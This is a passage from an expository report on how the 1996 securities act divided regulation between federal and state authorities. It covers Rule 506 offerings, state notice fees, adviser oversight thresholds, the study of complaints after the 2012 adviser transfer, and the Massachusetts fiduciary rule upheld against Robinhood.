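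| Rule 506(c), advertising allowed | $24 billion | $100 billion |
| Offshore sales and resales to large institutions | $1 trillion | $169 billion |
| Regulation A | $1.2 billion | Not reported |
| Rule 504, for offerings up to $10 million | $300 million | Not reported |
| Crowdfunding | $235 million | Not reported |

Rule 506 accounted for about two thirds of the money raised in exempt offerings, or $2.4 trillion of $3.6 trillion. For companies alone, its share was about 29 percent, because offshore and institutional sales are so large. Excluding those sales, companies raised more than 99 percent of their exempt money under Rule 506. They raised $402 billion under the rule, compared with $47 billion through initial public offerings (IPOs), a company's first sale of shares to the public. In calendar 2025, issuers raised $2.4 trillion through 34,553 offerings under Regulation D, up from $2.1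 trillion in 2024, according to SEC figures reprinted by Mondo Visione. Nearly all of that money was raised under Rule 506.

These totals come from Form D filings, so they exclude issuers that fail to file and private placements made directly under the statute.

The totals are also misleading about who is exposed. Pooled funds raised about five sixths of the Rule 506 money, most of it through funds open only to very wealthy investors. State review would probably have added little for a pension fund buying into one of those. But funds made slightly fewer than half of the offerings. Operating companies made the rest, and 82 percent of those that used Regulation D over the past three years were less than three years old. An individual with a $1.1 million net worth is more likely to be investing in one of these companies than in a fund.

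### Private capital and the decline in stock-market listings

The number of companies listed on US exchanges peaked at about the time of the act and later fell by roughly half. In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020), the finance scholars Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa link this decline to the act. They conclude that the act increased the supply of private capital to late-stage startups, which can now grow to a size few private firms used to reach. As a result, fewer startups go public, and those that do are older. Ewens and Farre-Mensa attribute this to founders using their increased bargaining power over investors to stay private longer, rather than to a failure of the IPO market.

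The growth of private capital and the rising age of companies at their IPOs can be measured directly. The act's role in these trends has to be inferred, which is difficult because Congress changed the law for the whole country at once and left no state under the old rules for comparison. Ewens and Farre-Mensa themselves call the act one of several factors.

Even if the 1996 act did keep companies private for longer, its provision on private funds may have mattered more than the end of state registration. The act created a new kind of private fund, open only to investors with several million dollars or more, and freed it from the old limit of 100 investors. The SEC staff report shows that these funds now raise the vast majority of pooled money under Regulation D.

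### Fraud and the disqualification rule

State regulators reported in the early 2010s that private offerings were the most common product in their enforcement cases. This is a reason for concern, but it does not measure how common fraud was, because it reflects only the cases regulators chose to bring in a market with tens of thousands of offerings a year. Form D filings give the number of offerings, but no filing records which ones turned out to be fraudulent. To show that preemption increased fraud, a researcher would need comparable figures from before and after 1996, or for similar offerings with and without review. Individual cases can show only how fraud gets through without review. For example, a state that applied the model exemption's bar might well have kept Jeffreys out of the market, because he already had a fraud conviction.

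Congress partly closed that gap in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis. According to Campbell, an early draft would have ended the preemption of Rule 506 offerings. The final act kept preemption but required the SEC to write a rule within a year disqualifying felons and other "bad actors". It also excluded the value of an investor's home from the net worth test for accredited investors, which reduced the number who qualified.

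The SEC took three years to adopt Rule 506(d). It did so in July 2013, on the same day that it allowed advertising under Rule 506(c). The rule covers the issuer, its directors and executive officers, its largest shareholders, its promoters and anyone paid to find investors. The issuer cannot use Rule 506 if any of them has a relevant record, such as a criminal conviction connected with securities, a court injunction or certain orders from federal or state regulators, mostly from the previous five or ten years. Events from before the rule took effect do not disqualify the issuer, but it must disclose them. An issuer that took reasonable care and still missed a disqualified person keeps the exemption, and the SEC can grant waivers.

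This gives states some leverage over national offerings again. In *California Issuers Beware* (2025), the lawyer K. Bradley Rogerson warns that a settlement with California's financial regulator may count as a disqualifying event even if the violation was unintentional. He writes that this could be "catastrophic" for a real estate sponsor that raises all its money under Regulation D.

But the rule relies on issuers to investigate their own people, and no official checks the result before the sale. It also does nothing to stop first-time fraudsters. Its effect on state power depends on the *Earthboard* decision. Under *Earthboard*, a disqualified issuer that sells anyway does not meet the terms of Rule 506, so its securities are not covered securities and state registration law applies. Under *Temple*, the same issuer could have avoided state registration law just by claiming the exemption.

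### Campbell's case for preemption and the regulators' case for review

Rutheford Campbell thinks Congress should have preempted more state rules. In *The Insidious Remnants of State Rules Respecting Capital Formation* (2000), he called the act's benefit to capital formation "dismal". Preemption for mutual funds saved money but helped businesses raise capital only indirectly. The act did not extend preemption to Regulation A, Rule 504, intrastate offerings and private sales made directly under the statute, which he called "the lifeblood of small issuers". The bill as first introduced would have preempted state registration of everything except intrastate offerings.

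Campbell's best evidence is the choices small issuers make. Rule 504 was designed for them and at the time covered offerings up to $1 million, with no required disclosure and no test of buyers' wealth or sophistication. Yet in his sample of 7,880 Regulation D offerings, 78.6 percent of those of $1 million or less used Rule 506. Of the 230 such Rule 506 offerings he examined more closely, 203 were limited to accredited investors. Because only Rule 506 preempts state registration, he infers that small businesses gave up most of their potential investors to avoid it.

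Issuers do favor Rule 506 over Rule 504, and the preference seems to have lasted, given that Rule 504 raised just $300 million in the latest SEC figures. Their motive is harder to establish. A founder whose backers are all wealthy gives up nothing by choosing Rule 506, and may want to raise more later without a cap. Still, the gap is so large that state registration probably explains much of it. Preemption tends to draw business toward the offerings it covers, so the conditions on those offerings end up governing most of the market.

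Campbell wants states to spend more on fraud enforcement, but he argues that state registration adds no protection because investors would still have federal registration and federal and state antifraud laws without it. That argument is reasonable for offerings registered with the SEC, but it does not fit Rule 506 offerings, which have no federal registration. Investors in those offerings depend on antifraud law, the conditions of the exemption and their own judgment. Campbell also predicted in 2016 that the SEC would never remove any material part of states' registration authority. The SEC's May 2026 proposal on registered offerings would prove him wrong if the agency adopts it.

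In its August 2026 letter, NASAA, which represents state securities regulators, argues that state review makes offerings safer and fairer before anyone buys. The letter concerns unlisted registered offerings and other preemption bills, not Rule 506, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to Rule 506 offerings, which no federal examiner reviews. NASAA has also defended the states' remaining power, filing a brief in another federal appeals court in April 2007 to support California's right to require registration of offerings that don't meet Rule 506's conditions.

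The case for restoring state review is weakest on cost. NASAA quotes Ohio's regulator as estimating that state costs are generally less than 0.1 percent of total offering expenses. That estimate comes from registered offerings, often by very large funds, so it is a poor guide to what a startup raising $500,000 would pay to clear review in several states. Restoring full review would also burden thousands of offerings made only to institutions and wealthy funds, where its value is doubtful.

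A narrower remedy would let regulators see risky offerings earlier. In 2013 the SEC proposed requiring issuers to file Form D at least 15 days before they began advertising under Rule 506(c). This would have let regulators check the promoters' records before the public saw the offer, without requiring regulators to approve it. The SEC never adopted the proposal.

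## Small offerings, notice filings and fees: what state regulators still administer

The 1996 act left states two jobs in regulating offerings: registering securities outside the covered classes, and collecting a copy of the federal filing and a fee for many covered securities. Collecting filings and fees takes less judgment than registration but brings in far more money.

### What states still register

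Apart from the unlisted offerings that the SEC now wants to remove from state review, most offerings that states register are small. Rule 504 of Regulation D lets a company raise up to $10 million in 12 months without registering with the SEC. But according to the SEC's *Exemption for limited offerings not exceeding $10 million*, the company must comply with the securities law of each state where it offers or sells. Issuers often use the rule for regional offerings that cross a few state lines, as the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* notes.

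| Offering | Federal review before sale | State review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sold only within one state | None | That state, unless it exempts the sale |
| Rule 504, up to $10 million a year | None | Each state of sale, unless it exempts the sale |
| Regulation A Tier 1, up to $20 million a year | SEC staff | Each state of sale |
| Registered with the SEC but unlisted | SEC staff, if they select it | Each state of sale |

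For offerings in the first two rows, a state examiner is the only official who might read the offering documents before investors buy. Many of the smallest sales are exempt even from this review. The model state law of 1956, for example, exempts offers to no more than ten people in a state within a year, subject to some conditions.

Less than three years after Congress cut back state registration, the SEC made it a safeguard in a federal rule. In the late 1990s, the SEC found that fraudsters were trading shares that very small companies had first sold under Rule 504. In response, its *Revision of Rule 504 of Regulation D, the "Seed Capital" Exemption* limited when issuers could advertise to the public and sell freely tradable shares. The main way to qualify was to register the offering under a state law that required a public filing and delivery of a disclosure document to investors before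 the sale.

### A small offering from filing to clearance

A state usually reviews an offering in one of two ways. If the issuer is also registering with the SEC, the state uses registration by coordination. In Wisconsin, according to the Division of Securities' *Registration by Coordination*, the issuer pays $1,500 for a one-year registration and submits a few standard forms with its SEC registration statement. State and federal clearance can take effect together if the state has no outstanding objections. If the issuer is not registering the offering with the SEC, the state conducts its own full review, called registration by qualification. Either way, an examiner may send the issuer a letter listing deficiencies, and the issuer answers or amends until the state clears or refuses the offering.

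An issuer selling in several states could face several such letters, so state regulators created a joint procedure. Suppose the Montana brewery from the earlier example outgrows its home state and wants to raise $5 million from the public in Montana, Idaho and Washington under Tier 1. If all three states take part, the protocol that NASAA (2014) adopted for Regulation A works as follows:

1. The brewery sends one application to Washington State, which runs the program for all participating states, and pays each state's fee separately.
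2. Within three business days, Washington identifies a lead disclosure examiner and, if any of the states conducts merit review, a lead merit examiner.
3. The lead examiners draft a comment letter within ten business days.
4. The other states have five business days to add comments, and the leads may treat silence as agreement.
5. The leads revise the letter within three business days and send it to the brewery.
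6. The leads answer each of the brewery's replies within five business days. Once a lead examiner clears the application, the other states of that type have agreed to clear it too.

Steps 2 to 5 add up to 21 business days, and NASAA says the leads will clear an offering with no deficiencies within that time.

The states also gave up some substantive requirements. The rule requiring promoters to hold a minimum stake does not apply. If the brewery's founders have to lock up cheap stock, they get half of it back a year after the offering and the rest a year later. Merit rules unique to one state do not apply either, according to NASAA's *Coordinated Review FAQs*. Several states may still require audited accounts, usually depending on the size of the offering. The joint review cannot start until every state has received its fee, because many have no legal authority to begin without one.

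NASAA has counted 46 states in the coordinated review program, but few issuers used it at first. While the SEC was still writing its 2015 rules for Regulation A, a law firm's post on JD Supra reported that apparently only one issuer had completed a coordinated review. The SEC's Tier 2 rule then exempted the larger issuers, which were the most likely to sell in many states, from state review.

### Notice filings and the power to suspend sales

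For a mutual fund or a Rule 506 offering, the state's role is mostly clerical. Section 18(c)(2) lets a state require copies of the issuer's SEC filings, a report of sales in the state if those filings do not include one, a fee, and the issuer's consent to be sued there. The state may use the filings "solely for notice purposes" and to calculate the fee.

Issuers owe no state filings or fees for listed securities. For crowdfunded securities, they owe filings and fees only in their home state and in any state whose residents buy at least half of the issue.

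If an issuer fails to file or pay, section 18(c)(3) allows the state to suspend sales within its borders. This power has no expiry date. For the first three years, until October 1999, a state could also require an issuer that refused to pay to register its securities despite the federal exemption. An issuer that paid late or paid too little could avoid this by promptly correcting the mistake.

The three-year power was not in the bill that the House Committee on Commerce approved. That bill also provided only that states' existing fees "may continue to be collected", whereas the U.S. Code now uses "shall". The changes are consistent with a concern that NASAA and several state regulators had raised with the Congressional Budget Office, that some states' fee laws would not survive a legal challenge once the federal bill passed. For instance, if a state's law charged a fee for registering a security,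 a fund might argue that it owed nothing once it no longer had to register. The three years gave legislatures the time they needed to rewrite such laws. A year after the act, more than 30 states had introduced bills to adapt their laws and nearly 20 had passed them, but some legislatures were not due to meet until 1998.

### Why fees mattered to the bargain

According to *Mutual Fund Sales Notice Fees* (Geffen 2012), Congress kept the fees so that the states would accept preemption. Estimates from the Congressional Budget Office make this plausible. In June 1996 the office estimated that the fees the House bill preserved brought states $210 million to $240 million a year. It estimated that the bill would cost them about $15 million a year in other fees, including $5 million from listed securities and up to $10 million from licensing salespeople.

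Six days earlier, the office had estimated the loss at more than $125 million. It lowered the estimate after what it called a technical change to the wording on state registration. The lower figure put the bill under the $50 million threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. Members of Congress can raise a procedural objection to a bill that imposes costs on states above that threshold. States were therefore losing little income, even though they were giving up a good deal of authority.

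State securities regulators' income held up after the 1996 preemption. GAO's *Expenditures and Revenues of State Securities Regulatory Agencies* (2000), a survey by Congress's audit office, found that 41 state and territorial agencies took in $546.9 million in 1999 and spent $87.8 million. South Dakota's agency, for example, collected $28.6 million and spent about $346,000. Offerings and notice filings supplied 57 percent of the agencies' combined revenue, and licensing supplied nearly all the rest. Among agencies that gave a breakdown, notices from investment companies brought in many times more than registrations did.

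In many states the surplus goes into the general fund. Some of it may still pay for securities work, such as criminal prosecutions by other agencies, in which case the surplus overstates the profit. The SEC also ran a surplus that year, collecting more than five times what it spent.

Recent figures are larger. The Texas State Securities Board's *Operating Budget for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows $158.1 million in securities fees for fiscal 2025, about 19 times what the whole agency spent. The board spent only $416,475 on registering securities, and about five staff processed more than 58,000 filings. Vermont, with roughly 650,000 residents, collected about $40.8 million from mutual fund notices and renewals in fiscal 2023, according to a fee table from the Vermont Legislature (2024), compared with the $7.4 million it reported from such notices in 1999. The act allows this growth because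 it froze fees at their 1996 levels only until a state chose to change them.

The charges vary widely. A fund that offers $10 million of its shares in Wyoming pays the state $200 every other year, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Notice Filings*. For the same offering in Nebraska, the Department of Banking and Finance charges 0.1 percent of the amount offered in the state, or $10,000 a year. Neither state may review the fund's prospectus.

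Geffen calculated that Nebraska, Texas, Washington, Minnesota, Wisconsin and West Virginia, with 15 percent of the US population, collected roughly half of all mutual fund notice fees, or about $200 million a year. He argues that their fees are unconstitutional whether courts treat them as regulatory charges or as taxes. Geffen advises fund companies, which would get the money back if he were right. But the GAO and Texas figures support his factual point that what states collect bears little relation to what regulation costs them.

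In 1996, Congress took away states' power to require registration of certain securities but let them keep collecting the fees. A federal AI bill could offer states the same arrangement only if they already collected comparable sums under the rules it preempted.

### The SEC's 1997 uniformity study

The act also required the SEC to report within a year on how uniform state rules had become for securities that were not covered. The SEC sent surveys to 51 securities administrators, 1,083 issuers, 220 broker-dealers and 587 law firms, and posted them on its website. It received answers from 46 state regulators but only 60 issuers, 25 law firms, 15 broker-dealers and a few others. The study is therefore a good record of what state rules required but a weaker guide to how often they caused trouble, because companies with a complaint had more reason to reply.

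The SEC found real progress toward uniformity among the states. Of the 43 states that reviewed non-exempt share offerings, 37 had joined an earlier coordinated review program for offerings of $5 million to $20 million, though the program had handled only two offerings by September 1997. Thirty-six states had adopted a common 50-question form for small companies, and 28 applied some or all of NASAA's model merit standards.

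But states still made different demands of issuers. One law firm described an offering in 15 states, three of which raised merit objections over issues such as cheap stock and expenses. The issuer could not satisfy two of those states and withdrew the offering there. A broker-dealer reported that ten of the 21 states in another offering required the company to put shares in escrow, for varying periods. CRAGAR Industries, which was listing on the Boston Stock Exchange, found the states' comments "almost totally unrelated from state to state" and said that reviews took days in some states and weeks in others. States also differed on which investors could buy, what warnings the documents had to carry, and which forms an issuer had to file.

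Notice rules varied too, even for covered securities. Most states required the Rule 506 notice within 15 days after the first sale there, as NASAA recommended. Some required it before any sale or even any offer, and others allowed 20 to 60 days afterward. A few asked for offering documents that the SEC did not collect. An issuer therefore still needed a lawyer to check each state's law, at least to find out what to send and when.

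Even so, preemption appears to have saved work. One lawyer compared a Rule 506 offering before the act with one after it and found that hours spent on state compliance fell from 146 to 41.7. This comparison comes from a single respondent, but it is one of the few measurements of the act's savings.

### Whether the differences have narrowed

The SEC did its study only a year after the act. Later evidence is piecemeal but suggests that state procedures have become more uniform. The western group that jointly reviews small company offerings had eight members in 1997 and now has eleven, according to the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions. Issuers can send many notices and fees through a single NASAA electronic system. New York no longer requires Rule 506 filings before closing. Merit standards have also become more uniform, at least for issuers that choose coordinated review,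 because participating states agree to apply NASAA's policies instead of their own.

Fees have converged least, and states have a budgetary reason to keep their own fee rules. NASAA's *Mutual Funds Fees Schedule* (2024) has separate columns for each state's initial, amendment, renewal and late fees, and for charges when a fund sells more shares than its fees covered. It also lists whether each state charges per fund, per portfolio within the fund, or per class of shares.

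## Brokers and investment advisers: two ways of dividing oversight

The 1996 act also changed who supervises the firms that sell securities and advise people about them. A broker-dealer, or broker for short, trades securities for customers or for itself and traditionally earns a commission on each trade. An investment adviser charges for advice, usually a regular fee based on how much money it manages for the client. Congress divided oversight of brokers by subject, so every broker answers to federal regulators on some matters and state regulators on others. It divided oversight of advisers by firm size, so each adviser answers mainly to either federal or state regulators.

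### Brokers: federal rules on finances, state rules on conduct

In section 103 of the act, Congress barred states from setting their own requirements for brokers on capital, custody, margin, financial responsibility, record-keeping, bonding, and financial and operational reporting. A state may keep a requirement on any of these subjects only if it matches the federal one. Capital rules require a firm to hold enough of its own money to absorb losses. Custody rules govern how it looks after customers' cash and securities, and margin rules limit how much it may lend customers to buy more. The SEC must consult state regulators periodically about whether the federal requirements are adequate, but it does not need their agreement.

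Capital and record-keeping rules are hard to set state by state because a firm has only one balance sheet and one set of books. Suppose federal rules required a broker to hold $250,000 in capital and one state required $400,000. A broker that wanted customers in that state would have to hold the higher amount, so the strictest state would in effect set the standard for the whole firm. Record-keeping rules could be worse, since a firm would have to meet the combined requirements of every state where it did business.

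How a broker treats a customer is easier to regulate locally, and here Congress left the states most of their power. States still license brokerage firms and their salespeople and police sales practices. The savings clause in section 18 covers "unlawful conduct by a broker or dealer" as well as fraud, which suggests that a state can discipline a broker for breaking the state's conduct rules without proving that the broker deceived anyone. In a short exchange in the Congressional Record, Markey asked Fields, with whom he had negotiated the core of the bill, whether its managers meant to leave state law on fraud, including brokers' sales practices, entirely unaffected. Fields confirmed that they did.

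### Customers who cross state lines

State licensing of salespeople causes trouble when customers travel. Take a retired teacher in Ohio whose broker's salesperson has an Ohio license but no Florida one. If she calls from a Florida hotel to sell some shares, Florida might treat the order as unlicensed business. Section 103 stops Florida from blocking the trade if all of these conditions hold:

- The brokerage firm has registered in Florida.
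- The salesperson has registered with at least one state and with the brokers' self-regulatory body, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and has nothing else on record that would rule out a Florida license.
- The teacher has had an account with the firm for at least 30 days, and the salesperson has handled it for at least 14.
- The salesperson holds a license in a state where the teacher lived, or spent 30 days in a row, during the past year.

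Up to three colleagues may fill in when the usual salesperson is away.

The exception does not cover long stays. If the teacher spends the winter in Florida, or moves there, the salesperson must apply for a Florida license within ten business days of the trade or of learning about the stay, whichever is later. The salesperson may keep trading for her for up to 60 days while Florida considers the application, unless the state denies or suspends it sooner. Congress removed one nuisance but kept state licensing for anyone who does lasting business with a state's residents.

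### Advisers: a line at $25 million

Title III of the act added section 203A to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Under that section, an adviser regulated by its home state may not register with the SEC unless it manages at least $25 million or advises a registered investment company, such as a mutual fund. Congress let the SEC raise the $25 million threshold by rule. Only securities portfolios that the adviser supervises continuously count toward it, so an adviser who gives a wealthy family one-time advice cannot count the family's assets.

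Once a firm registers with the SEC, no state may require it to register, obtain a license or otherwise qualify as an adviser. States kept three powers over these larger firms:

- They may require notice filings and fees, as they do for mutual funds, and they had the same three-year power over firms that refused to pay.
- They may license the firm's investment adviser representatives, the individuals who deal with clients, if those individuals have a place of business in the state.
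- They may investigate the firm and its staff for fraud and bring enforcement actions.

Congress left most firms below the line to the states but limited what each state could require of them. If a small adviser complies with its home state's rules on records, capital and bonding, no other state may impose stricter ones. A state also may not require an adviser to register if the adviser has no office there and has had fewer than six resident clients in the past 12 months, although the state's fraud law still applies. Small advisers therefore follow a single standard on some of the same subjects as brokers, but their home state sets it rather than the federal government.

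Size thresholds are easy to apply, which helps explain why bills on AI developers also use them, but they are a crude measure of how much protection clients need. An adviser with $20 million under management may hold the entire savings of 73 retired couples, while one with $2 billion may serve a few pension funds with their own experts. Congress seems to have been thinking more about regulators' workload than clients' vulnerability. In a statement printed in the Record, Markey called the split an "equitable compromise" and described it simply as giving primary responsibility for large advisers to the SEC and for small ones to the states.

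### Dingell's objection

John Dingell of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Commerce, supported the bill but told the House he was "deeply disappointed" by its provisions on advisers. The House had twice passed measures to give the SEC more money and stronger tools against dishonest advisers and financial planners. Dingell blamed the Senate for their absence from the final bill, which he said essentially kept the status quo at the expense of "the little investor".

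The act did authorize up to $20 million a year in extra funds for the SEC to enforce the Investment Advisers Act. It also told the SEC to set up a telephone or electronic service through which investors could check an adviser's disciplinary record, and let it refuse or revoke registration over any felony conviction from the past ten years. But Congress still had to appropriate the money, and the authorization covered only two fiscal years. Markey, who admitted that the SEC had neglected advisers for too long, promised to fight for the appropriation. He also regretted that the act did nothing to improve disclosure of advisers' fees and conflicts of interest.

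Title III made the states the main supervisors of most small advisers but set aside no federal money for that supervision. The states kept their existing fees, and the SEC could offer them training and technical assistance if they asked.

### The move to $100 million

In 2010 Congress moved more firms to state oversight through the Dodd-Frank Act. The act required many advisers to hedge funds and other private funds to register with the SEC for the first time. To free up SEC staff to oversee them, it gave the states responsibility for most advisers that managed between $25 million and $100 million. The SEC set out the details in June 2011, and the transfer took effect in January 2012. The SEC had expected about 3,200 firms to move, but rising share prices pushed some firms' assets above the limit, and by October 2012 it counted just over 2,300 that had moved.

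Firms in two states stayed with the SEC. Wyoming did not regulate advisers at all in 2012, and New York registered them but did not examine them. Congress was apparently unwilling to hand firms to a state that would not examine them, but it did not require states to have a minimum number of examiners.

A hypothetical adviser in Portland, Oregon, shows how oversight is divided. The firm opens with $18 million under management and a few clients in Washington State.

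| Assets managed | Main regulator under the 1996 line | Main regulator since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| $18 million | Oregon | Oregon |
| $60 million | SEC | Oregon, and Washington if it has six or more clients there |
| $150 million | SEC | SEC |

With $18 million under management, the firm registers in Oregon. It doesn't have to register in Washington while it has only five clients and no office there. If it takes on a sixth client there, Washington may require it to register too, but may not require more capital or more records than Oregon does.

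Under the original 1996 threshold, the firm would have moved to the SEC when it grew to $60 million, and both state registrations would have ended. Since 2012, it has had to stay registered with the states at that size. At $150 million, it moves to the SEC. Oregon and Washington can then ask only for copies of its federal filings and a fee, although Oregon may still license the representatives in its Portland office and either state may pursue it for fraud. If the firm had been in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2012, it would have been regulated by the SEC at all three sizes.

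The registration thresholds have not changed since, although the SEC raised a different threshold in November 2026. Federal agencies have to consider how new rules affect small businesses, and the SEC used to treat an adviser as small for this purpose only if it managed less than $25 million. Almazora (2026), in *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*, reports that the SEC raised that limit to $1 billion, so about two thirds of SEC-registered advisers count as small, up from about 3 percent. When the SEC proposed the change, The National Law Review noted that the proposal did not change the registration thresholds, though there were signs that SEC staff might reconsider those too.

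The same proposal revived the worry about resources that Dingell had raised 30 years earlier. SIFMA's *Small Entity Definition for Investment Advisers* did not oppose the change but warned of "explosive growth" in independent advisers without enough examinations to match. SIFMA is a securities industry trade group whose members include large brokers that compete with those advisers, so it has a commercial interest in seeing them examined more often.

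### What happened to complaints when the states took over

The 2012 transfer changed who supervised these firms but not the rules they had to follow, which gave economists a rare chance to compare state and federal supervision. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) followed 2,089 firms that moved to state supervision and 4,683 that stayed with the SEC. They excluded firms managing more than $1 billion because those firms differ too much from the ones that moved. Their data cover 89,752 individual representatives from 2009 to 2014.

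They measured how likely a representative was to receive at least one client complaint in a given year. Clients complain about things like unsuitable investments, excessive fees and outright fraud, and public databases list nearly all of these complaints. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the complaint rate changed in the two groups:

Effect = (change at firms that moved) − (change at firms that stayed)

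Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. The economists also adjusted for lasting differences between individuals and between firms, and for conditions in each state in each year.

The share of representatives who drew complaints each year rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at the firms that moved, relative to the others. The average over the period was 1.07 percent, so this was a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent. Complaints also cited breaches of fiduciary duty, the duty to put the client's interests first, more often than before.

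Complaints at these firms did not necessarily rise in absolute terms. Across the whole sample, the rate fell from 1.69 percent in 2009 to 0.68 percent in 2014. As a hypothetical example, if the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 percent at firms that stayed and from 1.3 to 1.15 percent at firms that moved, the estimated effect would be 0.35 percentage points even though both groups had improved.

A complaint is also not proof of misconduct, and nearly half of those in the sample were denied. Reuter (2018) raised this problem in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, his conference comments on an earlier version of the study. He pointed out that a new regulator might be better or worse at detecting real misconduct and might also produce more or fewer false alarms. If state regulators were more attentive to local investors, complaints could rise because supervision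 had improved.

The published study gives good evidence that the increase in complaints did not come from better supervision drawing more of them out. If it had, the increase should have been largest where state regulators were strongest. Charoenwong and colleagues found that it was largest in states whose regulators had fewer staff per adviser, slower budget growth or lower salaries, and at firms far from the regulator's office. Within firms, it was larger among representatives who already had complaints against them. Most of the increase came from firms whose clients were not wealthy enough to count as accredited investors, which makes it unlikely that sophisticated clients were doing the regulator's job. The result also held when the economists limited the comparison group to similar-sized firms in New York and Wyoming.

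The size of the effect is less certain. After losing a third of its smaller firms, the SEC may have been able to supervise the rest more closely, so part of the gap may reflect better federal supervision rather than worse state supervision. The economists acknowledge this and call the magnitude suggestive. Their estimate also fell as they revised their work. An early draft, *Investment Adviser Regulatory Jurisdiction and Reported Misconduct* (2017), put the relative increase at 60 percent.

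The study is therefore good evidence that clients suffer when supervision moves to a regulator without enough staff, but much weaker evidence that states are bad supervisors in general, because the gap depended heavily on each state's resources. According to the economists, policymakers discussed what the new filings would cost firms but not whether the states could handle the work. Dingell had worried about the SEC's lack of resources, and Congress later eased that shortage partly by giving the work to state regulators, who were often short of staff themselves.

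### The Massachusetts fiduciary rule

Dividing oversight of brokers by subject has raised a different question, about how far a state may go in regulating conduct. Advisers have long owed clients a fiduciary duty. Brokers traditionally had only to recommend investments that were suitable for the customer, so they could favor a suitable product that paid them more. The distinction made sense while brokers mostly carried out orders. But many began to offer advice and to call themselves financial advisers or consultants, and research for the SEC found that customers could not tell brokers and advisers apart.

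Dodd-Frank allowed the SEC to hold brokers to the same standard as advisers, and a 2011 SEC study recommended doing so. The SEC chose a middle course in 2019 with Regulation Best Interest. A broker that makes a recommendation to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest and may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. It must disclose conflicts, take reasonable care, and keep policies to manage conflicts and ensure compliance. The regulation does not define "best interest".

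William Galvin, the Massachusetts secretary of state and one of the two regulators who had challenged the SEC in *Lindeen*, thought the SEC's rule was barely stronger than the old suitability test. He had warned the SEC in 2018 that Massachusetts would write its own rule if the federal one was too weak, and in March 2020 he did. Under the Massachusetts rule, a broker that advises a retail customer owes duties of care and loyalty. It must make all reasonably practicable efforts to avoid conflicts of interest, and it must make recommendations without regard to anyone's interests but the customer's. Disclosing a conflict is not enough to satisfy the duty of loyalty.

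The rule applies to brokers outside the state, including online brokers, if they advise Massachusetts customers. Brumme (2024) points this out in *SJC Holds Broker-Dealers Serving Massachusetts Customers to a Fiduciary Standard*. She had worked on a brief for the US Chamber of Commerce in the case that followed.

### *Robinhood v. Secretary of the Commonwealth*

Galvin's office first tried to use the rule against Robinhood, which runs a trading app popular with young investors. In a 2020 complaint, the office argued that features such as lists of the 100 most popular stocks amounted to recommendations. Robinhood replied that its customers make their own decisions and that it gives no advice. It also sued to have the rule struck down. A trial judge agreed that Galvin had exceeded his authority, and Galvin appealed.

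In *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another*, Wendlandt (2023) reversed that decision for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. Much of her opinion concerns state law. The state's securities statute lets the secretary discipline brokers for "unethical or dishonest conduct", and she held that he could define the phrase to include a breach of fiduciary duty. Robinhood argued that the phrase referred to existing industry norms, under which brokers were not fiduciaries. Wendlandt answered that the industry itself had abandoned those norms when brokers started selling advice.

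Robinhood's federal argument was conflict preemption. Robinhood said the SEC had deliberately rejected a full fiduciary standard to keep a range of affordable services available to small investors. On this view, Regulation Best Interest was a ceiling, and a stricter state rule would obstruct the federal purpose. The argument had some support in the SEC's explanation of the regulation, where the agency predicted that applying the advisers' standard to brokers would significantly reduce investors' access and choice and raise their costs.

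Wendlandt rejected it for several reasons. Courts presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law in fields that states have traditionally regulated, such as securities. Congress and the SEC also knew that many states already imposed fiduciary duties on brokers. California, Missouri, South Carolina and South Dakota did so strictly, and a dozen others did so in some circumstances. Some commenters had urged the SEC to say whether its regulation preempted such laws, but it declined, calling the question too speculative.

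She also relied on two Supreme Court cases about car safety. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal rule let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints because regulators thought a mix would make cars safer in the long run. The Court held that a state lawsuit could not in effect require airbags. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal rule let carmakers choose between two types of seat belt for one rear seat, mainly to save money. The Court allowed a state lawsuit that would in effect require the safer belt, because preserving the carmakers' choice was not an important federal goal. Wendlandt thought the SEC's wish to preserve investor choice "to the extent possible" was more like the cost savings in *Williamson*. Because the regulation's main purpose was to protect investors, and a stricter state rule served the same purpose, she concluded that Regulation Best Interest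 set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

The seat belt comparison is debatable, since the SEC gave investor choice more weight than a passing remark about cost. The SEC's silence on preemption is the better ground for the decision, because the agency could have declared its regulation a ceiling and had been asked to do so. The ruling binds only Massachusetts courts, so a court elsewhere could still treat the federal regulation as a ceiling. Ropes & Gray's *Massachusetts Court Validates Broker-Dealer Fiduciary Duty Rule* (2023) explains that brokers in Massachusetts have to comply with both the state and federal standards.

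Wendlandt cited the 1996 savings clause as evidence that Congress wanted states to keep policing brokers, but she did not discuss section 103. That section would probably not have helped Robinhood, because a duty of loyalty is not among the subjects it lists, such as capital and custody. If Massachusetts also ordered brokers to write down why each recommendation served the customer and to keep the notes for ten years, section 103 would bar that record-keeping requirement unless federal rules already required the same records. The state can therefore require loyalty, but it has to prove violations largely from records that brokers keep for other reasons.

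The case also shows why it mattered that Congress let states keep licensing brokers. Galvin acted under the part of the state statute that governs registered firms, which allows him to fine a broker or suspend or revoke its registration. He would have less power over a large investment adviser, because Title III bars states from requiring SEC-registered advisers to register. The state therefore has no registration to revoke, and its enforcement power over the adviser is mostly limited to fraud.

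### The settlement

Robinhood settled instead of appealing, according to Atwood (2024). On 18 January 2024, it agreed to pay $7.5 million and change its practices (Raymond, *Robinhood settles Massachusetts gamification case for $7.5 million*, Reuters, 2024). The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024) also resolved an investigation into a 2021 data breach that exposed contact details of about 117,000 people in the state.

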